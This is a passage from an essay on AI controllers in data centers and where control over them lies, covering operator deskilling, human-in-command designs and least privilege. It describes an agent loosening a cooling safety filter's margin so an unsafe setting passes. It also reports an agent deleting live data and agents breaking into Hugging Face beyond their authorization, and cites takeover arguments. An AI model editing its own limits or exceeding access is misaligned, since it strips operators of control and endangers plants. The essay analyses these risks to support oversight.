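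The loss of operators' skill is harder to quantify. USENIX's *ACME*, a conference slide on the "automation irony", argues that automation takes over the easy tasks and leaves people the unfamiliar ones, which they handle badly under stress. Operators also get less hands-on practice, so they don't build up the rules and mental models they need for troubleshooting. Reed, in slides for a conference of site-reliability engineers, traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial process control, *Ironies of Automation*.

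Kulveit and colleagues add that skills can disappear before the software is ready, because companies stop training people for work they expect to automate. None of the field trials of cooling controllers measured how well operators could run the plant afterwards. A timed drill in which a night shift runs a plant by hand for a few hours would measure this better than an energy bill. Controllers can also improve operators' skills, as when Google's operators learned useful practices from the 2016 recommendations.

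*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence in its discussion of why an off switch may not be enough, but it doesn't treat delegation as proof that people have lost control. People may still have real decision rights, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. On that account, an operator with a tested fallback and trained staff can delegate a great deal and still reverse it.

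### Power held by people who set objectives and limits

Other writers attribute the power to companies and governments, and treat the machines as a means for people and institutions to gain power over one another. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats infrastructure as a source of structural power because it determines who gets access and who depends on whom. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites export controls and sanctions as evidence that outsiders can restrict a country's access to computing.

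The systems in Google's and Microsoft's data centers fit this description well. Microsoft's decision about whose machines count as urgent affects how many servers it can add. The price Google assigns to peak power helps determine whether flexible jobs wait for cleaner electricity, and changing a single weight in Autopilot's formula can change a job's memory limit. Someone who can change such a setting for a whole fleet has more influence over the fleet than the model that applies the setting.

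*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the term "human-in-command" for one version of this arrangement, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the conditions for escalation, and the AI works within them. The paper describes greater autonomy in critical infrastructure as acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

People with formal authority over these systems may still have little control in practice. The BCOOLER team wrote limits that contradicted one another, and AlphaEvolve's engineers relied on a simulator to predict how a formula would affect a fleet. Christiano describes leaders who discover that, despite "their nominal authority", they no longer control their institutions. Nothing published about these data centers suggests that this has happened there, though Google hasn't reported how often operators override its cooling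 controller.

Power over limits is also dangerous when people hold it. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask engineers to imagine the worst damage they could do to their own company, deliberately or by accident, and to consider how many emergency commands could cause a disaster through a single typing error. Their remedy, least privilege, gives each person or program only the access its task requires. BCOOLER's 12 permitted settings are an example, and few engineers with administrator access work within such tight limits.

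### General-purpose agents with access to the limits

A general-purpose agent is a language model that can plan several steps and use software tools. If one ran a cooling plant through the same 12 settings as BCOOLER, subject to the same checks, it would have the same authority, though its choices might be harder to predict. It would have much more authority if it could also edit the files that define the objective and the limits.

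BCOOLER's safety filter shows how small such an edit could be. In the earlier example, the filter rejected candidate A because a 1 °F margin for uncertainty raised its predicted temperature from 45.2 to 46.2 °F, above the 46 °F limit. If an agent halved the margin by changing α from 1 to 0.5, the total would fall to 45.7 °F and candidate A would pass. The controller would then choose it because its power estimate, 405 kW, would be the lowest among the passing candidates. The building management system could still detect nothing abnormal in any command. Its separate limits would protect the plant only if the agent couldn't edit those too.

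Switching off the agent wouldn't undo its edits, which might include changes to the fallback. Operators would also have to find and reverse every edit. By contrast, when control passed from BCOOLER back to the old program, that program's rules were intact.

*Tools Give Models Hands*, by petermccannstrain, describes an accident that shows the difference. A general-purpose agent using a standard infrastructure tool destroyed a user's live data after a reasonable request, because a single file was missing. Amazon's support staff found a usable copy and restored the data in about a day. Stopping the agent would not have brought the data back. The agent had made a mistake and showed no sign of resisting its user.

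More capable agents have also exceeded their authorization. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Cerbos' *The kill switch that never got pressed* credits security teams at both companies with detecting the activity, but finds no sign of a mechanism that would have cut the agents off automatically while they were running. Cerbos sells authorization software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The incident is evidence about agents that can write and run code, but little can be inferred from it about a network that outputs fan speeds, which cannot break into anything.

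An AI system's access can matter more than its capability. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a modest model whose actions are queued for review may be safer than a stronger, poorly logged model with direct access to a scheduler. AlphaEvolve already separates capability from access, because the general-purpose Gemini models behind it could only propose changes to the Borg formula.

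That separation may be hard to maintain. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano notes that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, and he expects that work to be automated too. Agents could then write the controllers, choose the objectives and propose the limits. The argument that power lies with the people who make those choices would no longer hold unless people kept the final decision and knew enough to make it.

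For high-risk or irreversible actions, *SoK* recommends that authority be limited, visible and reversible, with a human fallback. Under such a rule, an agent could propose a new temperature limit but couldn't approve it. Proposals would also need to be infrequent enough for people to review them carefully. If an agent proposed new limits every 15 minutes, as often as Google's early cooling tool sent instructions, reviewers would probably give them only a quick look.
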